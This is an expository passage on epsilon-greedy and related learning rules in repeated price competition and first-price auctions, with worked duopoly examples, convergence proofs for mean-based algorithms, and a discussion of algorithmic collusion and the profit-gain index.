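# Epsilon-greedy learning in repeated markets: convergence to equilibrium and misspecified outcomes

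## The learning rule, the market and the possible outcomes

Epsilon-greedy learning is a method for choosing repeatedly from a fixed list of actions whose payoffs are initially unknown. The program keeps an estimate of each action's payoff, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally takes one at random in case the estimates are wrong. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by acting and observing the reward. The textbook example is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler pays for every pull while trying to find the slot machine with the highest average payout.

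A shop can let such a program set its prices. The actions are then prices, the payoffs are profits, and the owner doesn't need to know customers' demand or rivals' costs. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, trace this proposal to a 1974 article by Rothschild and cite a count of more than 130 companies selling pricing software in 2021. Firms seldom disclose what that software does, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. The epsilon-greedy rule is a plausible and much-studied stand-in for commercial pricing programs, but nobody has shown that it is the industry standard.

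Learning is more complicated when two of these programs sell in the same market, because each firm's profit depends on its rival's price, which keeps changing as the rival learns too. The benchmark for competitive prices in such a market is the Nash equilibrium, at which no firm gains by changing its price alone. Whether two epsilon-greedy programs reach this equilibrium depends on seemingly minor details of the learning rule.

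### The rule

Suppose a firm can charge any price on a short list. For each price *a*, it stores an estimate Q(a) and a count N(a) of how often it has charged that price. In every period, the firm does the following:

1. With probability 1 − ε, charge the price with the highest estimate (the greedy price). With probability ε, draw a price at random from the whole list.
2. Observe the profit π.
3. Move the estimate for the price just charged towards that profit: Q(a) ← Q(a) + step × (π − Q(a)). Leave the other estimates alone.

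The random draw includes the greedy price, so a firm with two possible prices charges the non-greedy one with probability ε/2.

The step size determines how much weight past profits have in the estimate Q(a). Under the sample-average update, the step is 1/N(a), so Q(a) is the mean of all profits the firm has earned at price a. Under the constant-step update, the step is a fixed fraction α, so recent profits count more than older ones. With α = 0.1, a profit loses half its weight after about seven further updates. An estimate updates only when the firm charges that price, so if the firm charges it only once in twenty periods, the estimate can stay out of date for a long time under either rule.

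The exploration rate ε can stay constant or fall over time. Calvano and colleagues use ε = e^(−βt), where t counts periods. With β = 0.00001, the firm chooses at random 37% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about once in 22,000 periods after a million.

Most simulation studies of pricing use Q-learning, which extends the constant-step rule in two ways. The estimates can depend on a state *s*, such as last period's prices, and each update moves the estimate toward the profit just earned plus a discounted estimate of future earnings: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)], where s′ is the next state, δ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the prices a′ available in s′. Without the state and with δ set to zero, Q-learning reduces to the constant-step rule.

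### A market with two firms

Take two firms that sell similar products at zero cost. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells

q = 2.5 − p + 0.4r

units per period. Raising its own price by 1 costs the firm one unit of sales; a rise of 1 in the rival's price brings it 0.4 of a unit. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulate this same duopoly, with random noise added to demand.

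The firm's profit is p(2.5 − p + 0.4r). Holding r fixed, profit peaks where 2.5 − 2p + 0.4r = 0, so the firm's best response is p = 1.25 + 0.2r. At the Nash price, each firm is best responding to the other. Setting r = p gives 0.8p = 1.25, so p = 1.5625 and each firm earns 2.441. The Nash price is the competitive benchmark, but it is still well above cost because the products differ and some of each firm's customers will not switch.

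A single owner of both firms would set one common price to maximise the profit per firm, p(2.5 − 0.6p). The maximum is at the monopoly price, p = 2.5/1.2 = 2.0833, where each firm earns 2.604. The owner sets a higher price than independent firms would because some customers who leave one product buy the other, a gain that an independent firm ignores.

Many of the proofs in this field need a smaller problem, so let each firm choose only between these two prices. A firm's profit is then:

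| | Rival charges 1.5625 | Rival charges 2.0833 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.5625 (low) | 2.441 | 2.767 |
| Firm charges 2.0833 (high) | 2.170 | 2.604 |

A firm earns more by charging the low price whatever its rival does, by 0.271 if the rival charges the low price and by 0.163 if it charges the high one. But both firms earn less when both charge the low price than when both charge the high price. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium is for both firms to charge the low price. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) also models price competition as a prisoner's dilemma, with the four profits ordered T > R > P > S (here 2.767, 2.604, 2.441 and 2.170).

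A firm free to choose any price, rather than only two, would respond to a rival's price of 2.0833 with 1.6667 instead of 1.5625. Two-price results do not necessarily carry over to markets where a firm can undercut by a little. The four profits in this example are in the exact ratio 51 : 48 : 45 : 40, which makes it possible to follow the learning by hand.

### A few periods by hand

Let firms A and B use sample averages with ε = 0.1. Each firm first tries every price once. When two estimates tie, it charges the lower price, a convention Calvano and colleagues also adopt.

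| Period | A charges | B charges | A's profit | B's profit | A's estimates (low / high) | B's estimates (low / high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high (trial) | high (trial) | 2.604 | 2.604 | – / 2.604 | – / 2.604 |
| 2 | low (trial) | low (trial) | 2.441 | 2.441 | 2.441 / 2.604 | 2.441 / 2.604 |
| 3 | high | high | 2.604 | 2.604 | 2.441 / 2.604 | 2.441 / 2.604 |
| 4 | low (random) | high | 2.767 | 2.170 | 2.604 / 2.604 | 2.441 / 2.459 |
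| 5 | low (tie) | high | 2.767 | 2.170 | 2.658 / 2.604 | 2.441 / 2.387 |
| 6 | low | low | 2.441 | 2.441 | 2.604 / 2.604 | 2.441 / 2.387 |
| 7 | low (tie) | low | 2.441 | 2.441 | 2.572 / 2.604 | 2.441 / 2.387 |
| 8 | high | low | 2.170 | 2.767 | 2.572 / 2.459 | 2.523 / 2.387 |

After the opening trials, both firms wrongly rank the high price above the low one, because they tried each price at the same time. Both charge the high price in period 3. A's lone experiment with the low price in period 4 undoes this. A earns 2.767, which brings its estimates for the two prices level. B charges the high price for two periods while A charges the low one, so B's estimate for the high price falls below its estimate for the low price. From period 9 both charge the low price. If neither firm experiments again, A charges the high price once more, in period 41, because its estimate for the low price falls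 towards 2.441 while its estimate for the high price stays at 2.459. A then earns 2.170 and returns to the low price.

The outcome differs if the firms start the same way, with each estimate set to its first profit, but update with a constant step of α = 0.1. A's experiment in period 4 raises its low-price estimate only from 2.441 to 2.474, B's high-price estimate falls to 2.561, and both firms return to the high price in period 5. A would need seven experiments in which it alone tried the low price, with nothing else intervening, before its low-price estimate exceeded its high-price estimate. Sample averages adjust faster here because their step is large in the first few trials, but after a hundred trials of a price their step is 0.01, a tenth of the constant step.

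The order in which the firms first try the prices also matters. If they had tried opposite prices from each other in periods 1 and 2, both would have recorded 2.767 for the low price and 2.170 for the high one, and both would have charged the low price from period 3.

### Why the guarantee for one learner fails for two

Suppose that B does not learn and charges the high price in a random share h of periods. A's average profit is then 2.441 + 0.326h from the low price and 2.170 + 0.434h from the high price, so the low price earns at least 0.163 more. With a constant ε, A charges each price with probability at least ε/2 in every period, so it keeps trying both. By the law of large numbers, its sample averages approach the true averages. Once the errors stay too small to reverse the ranking, the low price remains the greedy price, and A charges it in a fraction 1 − ε/2 of periods.

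A falling ε also removes that last fraction of waste, provided it falls slowly enough that the random trials never stop. A rate of 1/t is slow enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The exponential schedule falls too fast. It produces about 1/β random draws in total, which is plenty in practice but leaves some chance of settling on the wrong price when profits are noisy. Constant-step estimates keep fluctuating, but with a small α they stay near the true averages, which is usually enough to rank two prices correctly.

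Every step of this argument uses a fixed h. When B learns as well, B's behaviour depends on what A has been charging, and A's two estimates stop being comparable. The estimate for the low price averages over the periods in which A charged low, the one for the high price over the periods in which A charged high. Write h_L and h_H for the share of those periods in which B charged high. In the units of the ratio above, A's average is 45 + 6h_L for the low price and 40 + 8h_H for the high price. The high price looks better to A whenever

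8h_H > 5 + 6h_L.

If B's price has no connection with A's, the two shares are equal and the condition becomes 2h > 5, which is impossible because h cannot exceed 1. If B tends to charge the high price in the same periods as A, the condition can easily hold. With h_H = 0.9 and h_L = 0.2, A earns an average of 47.2 at the high price and 46.2 at the low price. Both averages are accurate, but A wrongly treats the difference between them as what it would lose by cutting its price while B kept pricing as before.

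*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) calls the matching that produces this error "synchronicity", defined as how often the rival matches a firm's action in the same round, given that action. Synchronicity can arise even though the firms have no information about their rivals, not even that they exist. Whether it lasts depends on how the firms experiment.

Such a learner has a misspecified model, meaning one that leaves out something important about its environment. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, apply the term to Q-learning in any game, because a firm's estimates depend only on its own actions while its payoffs depend on everyone's. The same problem arises with teams of robots and game-playing programs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls treating other learners as part of the environment "useful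 but dangerous". This approach is simple and has worked well in some settings, but it falsely assumes that the environment is stationary. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it was still an open question which conditions would make independent Q-learners converge, and to what. Learners can still reach equilibrium without a guarantee of convergence, as in the run above, where two learners with the wrong model found the Nash price in nine periods.

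Firms that estimate demand can have a misspecified model of another kind. Many pricing systems do not keep a separate estimate for each price. They fit a demand curve to past sales and charge the price that maximises profit along it. Wu and Zeevi call a seller oblivious if it fits the line q = a + bp to its own prices alone, and informed if it includes rivals' prices as well. An oblivious firm in the duopoly leaves out the term 0.4r, and what this does to its price depends on how the rival's price has been moving:

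- If the rival has stayed at 1.5625, the omitted term is a constant. The firm fits q = 3.125 − p and charges 1.5625, which is the Nash price.
- If the rival's price has moved in step with the firm's own, the firm fits q = 2.5 − 0.6p. Customers look less sensitive to price than they are, since each increase coincided with an increase next door, and the firm charges 2.0833, the monopoly price.

In both cases the line fits the data perfectly and the firm's price is optimal given the line. Economists call such a resting point a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes it as a point where the action is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs are the best available fit to the data that the action generates.

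Adding the rival's price to the regression corrects the omission, but the firm still does not act strategically. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers predict a rival's next price by averaging its past prices, so they too treat a learning rival's pricing as more stable than it is.

### Where two learners can end up

With a constant ε, the prices firms charge never settle, because random trials never stop. The greedy price is more useful to track, so Banchio and Mantegazza count an action as learned if its estimate remains the highest from some point on. Simulations have to end, so Calvano and colleagues stop a run when neither firm's greedy choices have changed for 100,000 periods.

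The greedy prices can settle at the Nash equilibrium. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, pairs of epsilon-greedy sellers choosing among 21 prices ended close to it after 250,000 periods under three models of demand. The prices can also settle elsewhere, at a point determined by the market and the learning rule. For example, the oblivious firms whose prices move together settle at 2.0833.

The learners can also end up in a cycle. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated epsilon-greedy Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. When joint cooperation was profitable enough, the learners cooperated most of the time, defected together briefly, and then went back to cooperating. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute this to spontaneous coupling, a statistical link between the estimates of independent learners that makes them switch actions together. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, whose programs keep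 last period's prices in memory, 36% of sessions at one typical setting ended in a repeating cycle, usually of two periods.

Finally, prices can stay at a level that depends on the history of play. This happens in the two-price duopoly if the firms never experiment after their opening trials (ε = 0). Both firms stay at the high price permanently if their trials matched, or at the low price if their trials were opposite, even though the market is the same in both cases. Wu and Zeevi find a noisier version of this result with oblivious sellers whose experiments shrink over time. In three runs of the same duopoly over 10,000 periods, prices ended near the Nash price in one, near the monopoly price in another, and at no recognisable benchmark in the third.

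The average price may not show which of these outcomes occurred. A mean of 1.82 across many simulated runs might come from firms that all settled at that price, from firms cycling between 1.56 and 2.08, or from half the runs being stuck at 1.56 and half at 2.08. More random trials might dislodge the stuck runs but not change a price that the firms would have settled on anyway.

### High prices, collusion and the profit-gain index

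Any price above the Nash price is supra-competitive, whatever the cause. For most economists, collusion also requires a scheme of reward and punishment, in which each firm keeps its price high because a cut would bring retaliation that costs more than the cut earns. Calvano and colleagues argue that high prices alone do not prove collusion, since they may come from programs that have failed to optimise. A firm should want to replace that kind of program, but it has no such reason to replace one that has correctly learned that price cuts do not pay.

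By this standard the plain epsilon-greedy rule cannot collude. It stores one number per price and no record of the rival's behaviour, so it cannot punish a price cut. A rival's cut can still lower the rule's estimates and lead it to reduce its own price, as happened to B in the run above, but B would have reacted the same way to a slump in demand. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) makes a similar argument about firms that fit demand curves, whose prices can end up above the competitive level without any threat, learned or programmed.

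Other researchers use "collusion" more widely. Bichler and colleagues apply "algorithmic collusion" to any persistent supra-competitive outcome that learning programs produce without human design, and they quote the argument that the price harms consumers whichever mechanism produced it. That is a fair point about harm, but it helps less with the law. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) recounts how the law in the United States has relied for more than a century on banning secret deals between sellers. Two programs that have never exchanged a message have not made such a deal. Below, "collusion" has the narrow meaning unless an author's wider use is noted.

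To compare outcomes across markets, Calvano and colleagues define the profit-gain index

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

Δ is 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. In the duopoly, its denominator is 2.604 − 2.441 = 0.163. If both firms charge high half the time and both charge low the other half, Δ is 0.5. If one firm always charges high and the other always low, the average profit is 2.469 and Δ is 0.17. Wu and Zeevi compute the same ratio separately for each firm. In this last case, that method gives 2 for the low-priced firm and about −1.7 for the high-priced firm.

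Δ measures profit, which flattens out near the monopoly price. If both firms charge a price halfway between Nash and monopoly, Δ is already 0.75. Bichler and colleagues also report a price index, which helps keep readers from mistaking a Δ of 0.75 for a price three quarters of the way from Nash to monopoly.

Small positive values of Δ can also be misleading. Two firms that have both learned the low price but keep experimenting at ε = 0.1 have a Δ of about 0.02, only because their random trials sometimes push prices up. The list of permitted prices can have a larger effect. In the main setting of Calvano and colleagues, the exact Nash price is not on the list, and firms that round it up to the next available price have a Δ of about 0.12.

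## Proofs for learners that average all past profits

When a learner gives every past period the same weight, each new profit has less effect on its averages as periods accumulate. After a million periods, one more profit hardly changes an average, so the learner's behaviour shifts slowly enough to be tracked in a proof. Bichler and colleagues use this to prove that a class of learners reaches competitive prices. Firms stop charging prices that earn less on average, which makes further prices do badly, until only those at or next to the Nash price are left.

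### Mean-based algorithms

The theorem concerns mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best one's. Let u_s(a) be the profit that price *a* would have earned in period *s*, given what the rivals charged in that period. Its average before period *t* is

α_t(a) = [u_1(a) + u_2(a) + … + u_{t−1}(a)] / (t − 1).

An algorithm is mean-based if there is a sequence γ_t, falling to zero, such that whenever another price's average exceeds α_t(a) by more than γ_t, the algorithm charges *a* in period *t* with probability at most γ_t. The algorithm may therefore ignore large differences early on, but in the long run it has to act on even small ones almost every time.

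*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) lists epsilon-greedy with a falling ε as an example of a mean-based algorithm. To check this, we can take γ_t = ε_t. If another price's average profit exceeds that of *a* by more than ε_t, then *a* is not the greedy price, and the firm charges it only when a random draw selects it. This happens with probability ε_t divided by the number of prices, which is below ε_t. With a constant ε the check fails, because the firm keeps trying a bad price at random equally often, however low its average profit.

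The check depends on the definition of α_t(a), which averages over every period, including those in which the firm charged a different price. Unlike the ordinary sample-average rule, this requires a counterfactual update, in which the firm works out each period what all its other prices would have earned and revises every estimate.

The two kinds of average can rank prices differently. In the earlier example, B charged the high price in 90% of the periods when A did and in 20% of the others, and A's recorded profits averaged 47.2 at the high price and 46.2 at the low one. But if A charged each price half the time, B charged the high price in 55% of all periods, and the counterfactual averages are 44.4 for the high price and 48.3 for the low one. After a long history like this, a mean-based algorithm would almost never charge the high price, while ordinary epsilon-greedy would nearly always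 charge it.

Exp3, a randomised algorithm that also observes only the profit of the price it charged, avoids the problem by dividing each observed profit by the probability of charging that price. A profit observed at a price that had a probability of 0.05 therefore counts twenty times. On average, this reproduces what the price would have earned in every period. An epsilon-greedy firm also knows its own probabilities and could reweight in the same way, but the ordinary rule does not, so the theorem does not cover it, even when ε falls to zero.

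### How the proof works

The market in the theorem is a Bertrand competition, in which sellers set prices simultaneously and customers then decide how much to buy from each. In the earlier duopoly, q = 2.5 − p + 0.4r, a firm's best response to a rival's average price r is 1.25 + 0.2r. If each firm can only choose prices from 0 to 2.50 in steps of 0.05, its best response is the permitted price nearest to that value.

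Since r has to lie between 0 and 2.50, best responses lie between 1.25 and 1.75. Any price outside that range earns less than some price inside it, whatever the rival does. Once both firms stay inside the range, r does too, and the range of best responses shrinks again:

| Prices still in play | Best responses to them |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2.50 (51 prices) | 1.25 to 1.75 |
| 1.25 to 1.75 (11 prices) | 1.50 to 1.60 |
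| 1.50, 1.55 and 1.60 | 1.55 to 1.57 |
| 1.55 | 1.56 |

The last remaining price, 1.55, is the Nash price on this grid. Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. It requires the profit table, which the firms don't know, so Bichler and colleagues have to show that the firms' average past profits rule out the same prices.

The proof, which Bichler and colleagues set out in an appendix, starts with one firm. Suppose its rivals have kept to the prices still in play for a share P of all past periods. Against any mix of those prices, a price that is due for elimination loses to some alternative by at least δ, a positive number that depends on the game. In the other periods the alternative may have done worse, by at most D, the largest difference that a firm's own choice of price can make to its profit. The alternative's average lead is therefore at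 least

Pδ − (1 − P)D.

If P is close enough to 1, the lead is at least δ/2. Once γ_t falls below δ/2, the mean-based property implies that the firm charges the losing price with probability at most γ_t.

At the start P equals 1, because rivals cannot charge a price that isn't on the list, so all firms begin to abandon the first batch of prices. For the next round, Bichler and colleagues divide time into blocks, each longer than the last by a constant factor. The early periods, in which firms still charged the abandoned prices, become a small part of the history. P for the remaining prices therefore rises towards 1, and the second batch falls behind in average profit.

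This could fail if too many random trials land on abandoned prices. Azuma's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of random steps strays far from its expected value, implies that the chance of this is exponentially small in the length of a block. Because the list of prices is finite, the argument needs only finitely many rounds.

The argument gives a very conservative estimate of convergence time. In the duopoly with 51 prices, D is 3.06 and δ is only 0.0005, the gain to a firm from moving from 1.60 to 1.55 when its rival charges 1.60. The bound then guarantees a lead of δ/2 only if P is at least 99.992%, and with ε = 1/√t a rival's random trials alone keep P below that for more than 500 million periods. Simulated firms converge far sooner because a random price seldom has the worst possible effect. In some games, though, similar algorithms do need exponentially long to finish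 the elimination, as Wu, Xu and Yao found in work cited by Deng and colleagues.

### What the theorem guarantees

Every firm must use a mean-based algorithm and choose from a finite list of prices. The firms' algorithms may differ, profits may include bounded random noise that is independent across periods, and firms may enter at different times. Under these conditions, the share of periods in which all firms charge surviving prices tends to 1 with probability 1. This time-average convergence holds in any finite game. If only one price per firm survives, the probability that each firm charges that price in the current period also tends to 1, which is last-iterate convergence.

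In the two-price duopoly, elimination takes one round because the low price is better whatever the rival does. Two mean-based firms must therefore end up charging the low price. The cooperative cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza simulated in a prisoner's dilemma cannot persist among learners that use counterfactual averages and a falling ε.

With longer price lists, the result depends on how customers respond to prices. Bichler and colleagues prove it for two kinds of demand, assuming identical sellers:

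- Under linear demand, as in the duopoly, only the two grid prices on either side of the exact Nash price can survive. The condition is that a firm's own price affects its sales more than its rivals' average price does. The grid of 0.05 above left one survivor. With steps of 0.10, both 1.50 and 1.60 survive, and the theorem does not rule out switching between them.
- Under all-or-nothing demand, the cheapest seller serves the whole market and sellers with equal prices split it. Only the lowest price on the list survives, provided that every price is above cost and that no step on the grid exceeds the profit margin at the price below it.

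The second case needs a slightly different argument because no single alternative always earns more than the highest price. If rivals often charge the highest price together, a firm earns more by undercutting them by one step and taking every customer. If they rarely do, the highest price rarely sells anything, and the lowest price earns more. Both possibilities rule out the highest price, and the argument can then be repeated for the next highest.

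There is no proof for logit demand, a standard model in which customers choose among differentiated products. Bichler and colleagues found numerically that one price or two neighbouring prices survive, and that all of these are equilibrium prices.

Many algorithms have no regret, meaning that in the long run they earn at least as much per period as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. This more familiar guarantee would have been too weak here, because it ensures only that joint play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser concept than Nash equilibrium. Under all-or-nothing demand, Bichler and colleagues compute coarse correlated equilibria that contain dominated prices.

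### Experiments beyond the theorem

Most of the simulations by Bichler and colleagues use algorithms that the theorem does not cover. Their epsilon-greedy sellers keep ε constant and average only the profits they have earned. Other sellers use a version of Exp3 with a constant exploration rate, or Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average profit for each price from its current probability distribution and charges the price with the highest draw. Others use UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the average profit of rarely tried prices and charges the price with the highest total. Each pairing ran ten times in five duopolies, two of them with unequal sellers.

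Pairs using Exp3 or Thompson sampling ended near the Nash price, as the epsilon-greedy pairs did. The epsilon-greedy pairs got there quickly and with little variation between runs, which Bichler and colleagues attribute to the constant ε. The likely reason is that independent random trials weaken the link between the two firms' prices, so a firm's own records come close to the counterfactual averages and the theorem's reasoning applies approximately. This explanation was made after the fact and does not prove the result for the ordinary rule.

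Pairs of UCB sellers kept prices above the Nash level under all three kinds of demand, although prices moved erratically and varied widely between runs. UCB uses randomness only to break ties, so two copies with similar records tend to try the same prices at the same time. When both raise their prices, each records a higher profit for its new price, even though part of the gain comes from its rival's increase. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hansen, Misra and Pai, which also found that UCB sellers came to explore in step when profits contained little noise. Pairing UCB with a different kind of algorithm brought prices close to the Nash level, or slightly above it when the other algorithm was epsilon-greedy.

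According to the published abstract, supra-competitive pricing "vanishes as the number of competing sellers increases". The simulations in the preprint's appendix support a weaker claim. Prices fell as Bichler and colleagues added sellers, but they were still above the Nash level with ten sellers when all of them used UCB. When the ten sellers were a mix of UCB and Exp3, prices were high only if most used UCB.

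The algorithms that the theorem covers behaved as predicted, but at very different speeds. Multiplicative weights, which uses the profit that every price would have earned, reached low prices within a few iterations. The mean-based version of Exp3 took much longer, and Bichler and colleagues consider it impractical because its exploration rate falls so slowly.

Two further experiments show that convergence proved in the limit can be too slow to matter on a commercial time scale. In theory, late entry does not affect the long-run outcome. In the simulations, one seller was alone in the market for the first 50,000 periods and learned to charge a high price. Prices began to fall when a second seller entered, but they had not fully returned to the competitive level by period 250,000 with either Exp3 or Thompson sampling.

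The other experiment used a model of the American breakfast cereal market, with 24 products and five firms. When each program tried to maximize its whole firm's profit, about half of the five Thompson sampling runs still had high prices after 500,000 periods. Bichler and colleagues suspect that slow convergence explains this. They conclude that the risk of algorithmic collusion, in their wide sense of the term, is often overstated. Their duopoly results support this conclusion for sellers who start together and choose among 21 prices, but the evidence is weaker for late entrants and for markets with many products.

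### First-price auctions

In an auction, competition pushes prices up instead of down. The highest bidder in a first-price auction wins and pays its own bid. Deng and colleagues study repeated auctions in which each bidder has a fixed whole-number value for the item and bids a whole number below it. The winner gains its value minus its bid, and ties are broken at random.

Suppose that several bidders value the item at 10. A bid of 0 does worse on average than a bid of 1, which costs little more and beats every 0 instead of tying with it. Once nobody bids 0, a bid of 1 does worse than a bid of 2, and so on until everyone bids at least 8. Whether 9 is better than 8 depends on the number of bidders. If two bidders both bid 8, each wins half the time and gains 2 from a win, for an average of 1. A bidder who raises to 9 wins every time but gains only 1, so 9 is no better. If three bidders bid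 8, each averages only two thirds, so 9 is strictly better.

This tie is why Deng and colleagues get different results for two and for three bidders. Write v for the highest value:

| Bidders with value v | Outcome when all bidders are mean-based |
|---|---|
| Three or more | They converge to v − 1, both in time-average and in last-iterate |
| Two | They converge in time-average, either both to v − 1 or both to v − 2 |
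| One | Bids may not converge to an equilibrium in either sense |

With two top bidders, both outcomes are Nash equilibria, unless a third bidder has a value of v − 1, in which case only the higher one remains. Chance can decide which equilibrium the bidders reach. Deng and colleagues ran epsilon-greedy with ε = 1/√t a thousand times for two bidders who each had a value of 4. Both bid 2 in 868 runs and 3 in the other 132. With multiplicative weights, they reached 3 every time. The seller's revenue can be 50% higher in one run than in another of the same program in the same auction, even though the bidders are in equilibrium in both.

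With a single top bidder, Deng and colleagues simulated values of 8 and 6 over 20,000 rounds, again with ε = 1/√t. In equilibrium the strong bidder bids 6 and the weak one bids 5. The simulated bidders instead entered a cycle:

1. The strong bidder bids 6, so the weak one can win only when the strong one experiments. Against a random bid between 0 and 7, the weak bidder's expected gain from bidding b is proportional to (b + ½)(6 − b), which is 10.5 for a bid of 3 and 5.5 for a bid of 5. It drops to 3.
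2. The strong bidder finds that it can win with less and drops to 5.
3. The weak bidder returns to 5, where it wins half the ties.
4. The strong bidder returns to 6, which wins every time.

The strong bidder bid 6 in a growing share of rounds, apparently approaching all of them, so the winning price was mostly the equilibrium price. The weak bidder's bid frequencies kept oscillating, and Deng and colleagues do not know whether they would ever settle. These bidders used counterfactual averages, so the oscillation does not come from the gaps in an ordinary learner's records.

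### Where elimination stops

The general theorem of Bichler and colleagues applies to this auction too, but it guarantees very little. The strong bidder abandons 7, because 6 always wins and costs less, and 0, because some higher bid is always better. The weak bidder abandons none of its bids, because they are all equally good responses when the strong bidder bids 6 and it can gain nothing. This leaves bids of 1 to 6 for the strong bidder and 0 to 5 for the weak one, and the cycle stays within these limits.

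Experimentation then determines what the theorem leaves open. A weak bidder that never wins in equilibrium can profit only from the strong bidder's mistakes, and a bid of 3 is the most profitable response to them, however rare they are. So the equilibrium is not a rest point for any positive ε.

Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, found the opposite with more persistent exploration. Two epsilon-greedy bidders, whose ε never fell below 0.05, bid in repeated first-price auctions. Each learned separate estimates for each of ten possible values. Their greedy bids converged to the equilibrium, in which a bidder bids about half its value.

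The comparison doesn't show that a floor on ε cures the cycling, because the auctions also differ in how bidders get their values. Feng and colleagues drew new values for both bidders in every round. A bidder with a low value in one round may have a high one in the next, so its rival faces a wide spread of bids and can rank its own by how often they win, without depending on the other bidder's mistakes alone. With fixed values of 8 and 6, the weak bidder would still prefer 3 even with a floor of 0.05.

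Feng and colleagues also prove convergence for two mean-based bidders with uniformly drawn values, after an opening phase of purely random bids. Their proof requires the probability of choosing a clearly inferior bid to fall towards zero, so it does not cover their simulation with the floor.

Elimination can also stall without any ties. In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities, and the price falls as total output rises. If the price is 1 minus total output and firms have no costs, a firm's best response is to produce (1 − rivals' output)/2.

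With two firms, neither should produce more than 1/2. If neither does, neither should produce less than 1/4, and with that lower bound, neither should produce more than 3/8. Repeating this reasoning narrows the range toward 1/3, the Nash quantity, so on a fine grid mean-based firms end up close to it.

With three firms, the first step again rules out any output above 1/2. But a firm's two rivals can still produce any total from 0 to 1, and the best responses to those totals run from 0 to 1/2, so no more outputs can be ruled out. The remaining outputs include 1/6 for each firm, which adds up to the monopoly output. A third firm makes the Nash outcome more competitive but removes the guarantee that learners will reach it. Price competition with linear demand avoids this problem in the model of Bichler and colleagues, because sales depend on the average of the rivals' prices rather than their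 sum.

Firms may still learn the Nash quantities when elimination stalls, but proving this requires a different argument. Cournot competition with a linear price function is a potential game, which means that when any one firm changes its action, its gain equals the change in a single function shared by all firms. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that Exp3 converges to a Nash equilibrium in such games.

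Simulations with other learners have instead found prices above the Nash level. Bichler and colleagues list among these a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, who put Q-learners in a Cournot oligopoly. The mean-based proofs do not cover Q-learning with a constant step size, which neither weights past profits equally nor uses counterfactual updates.

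## Proofs and simulations for learners that weight recent profits more

The estimates of a constant-step learner never settle as long averages do, so researchers have studied such learners in two extreme cases. When the steps are tiny, random variation averages out and a pair of learners follows a predictable path, which in a prisoner's dilemma can lead to lasting cooperation. When experiments are extremely rare, the learners settle completely between one experiment and the next, and in a prisoner's dilemma they eventually defect.

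Cooperation means charging the high price, and defection means charging the low one. The learners have no memory of past prices, and each learner's preferred action is the one with the higher estimate.

### A catalogue of two-player games

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, mapped how epsilon-greedy Q-learners behave in every type of two-player, two-action game. Earlier work had mostly studied learners that gradually shift their probabilities towards the better action, and these reach a Nash equilibrium or circle around one. An epsilon-greedy learner instead switches abruptly, then almost stops updating its value estimate for the action it abandoned.

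Wunder and colleagues made the learning steps infinitely small and sorted the games by their Nash equilibria and by whether some other outcome gives both players a higher payoff than an equilibrium does.

| Nash equilibria of the game | No outcome is better for both players | Some outcome is better for both players |
|---|---|---|
| One, in which players randomise | Learners converge to it | Learners never settle |
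| Two without randomising, one with | Learners converge to one of the first two | Learners may or may not converge |
| One, with a dominant action for at least one player | Learners converge to it | Learners may or may not converge |

The prisoner's dilemma belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. In the version Wunder and colleagues simulated, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. If only one player defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. With ε = 0.1, two epsilon-greedy learners averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 per period. Two gradual learners ended up in mutual defection and earned 1 each.

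The epsilon-greedy learners went through irregular cycles. Both cooperated until one began to defect. The other's estimates then fell until it defected too, and eventually both returned to cooperation. Other starting values led to permanent defection. Within the cycles, the time spent cooperating grew in proportion to 1/ε, so rarer experiments meant more cooperation. Wunder and colleagues only sketch their proofs, and the catalogue has no simple formula for how much experimentation would prevent the cycles.

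### The sharing game

Banchio and Mantegazza derive such a formula for one family of prisoner's dilemmas. Two players each have 2 dollars, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally whether or not they contributed.

| | Other player contributes | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute (cooperate) | 2g | g |
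| Keep (defect) | 2 + g | 2 |

Keeping the money earns 2 − g more, whatever the other player does, so a higher g makes defection less tempting. It also makes mutual cooperation more valuable.

To make the learning tractable, Banchio and Mantegazza let updates arrive n times as often and make each one n times smaller. As n grows, the law of large numbers removes the randomness, and each estimate changes at its expected rate. This rate is α, times the probability of taking the action, times the average gap between the update's target and the current estimate. With discount factor δ, while both players prefer cooperation,

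dQ(C)/dt = α(1 − ε/2) [2g − εg/2 − (1 − δ)Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = α(ε/2) [2 + g − εg/2 + δQ(C) − Q(D)].

While both prefer defection,

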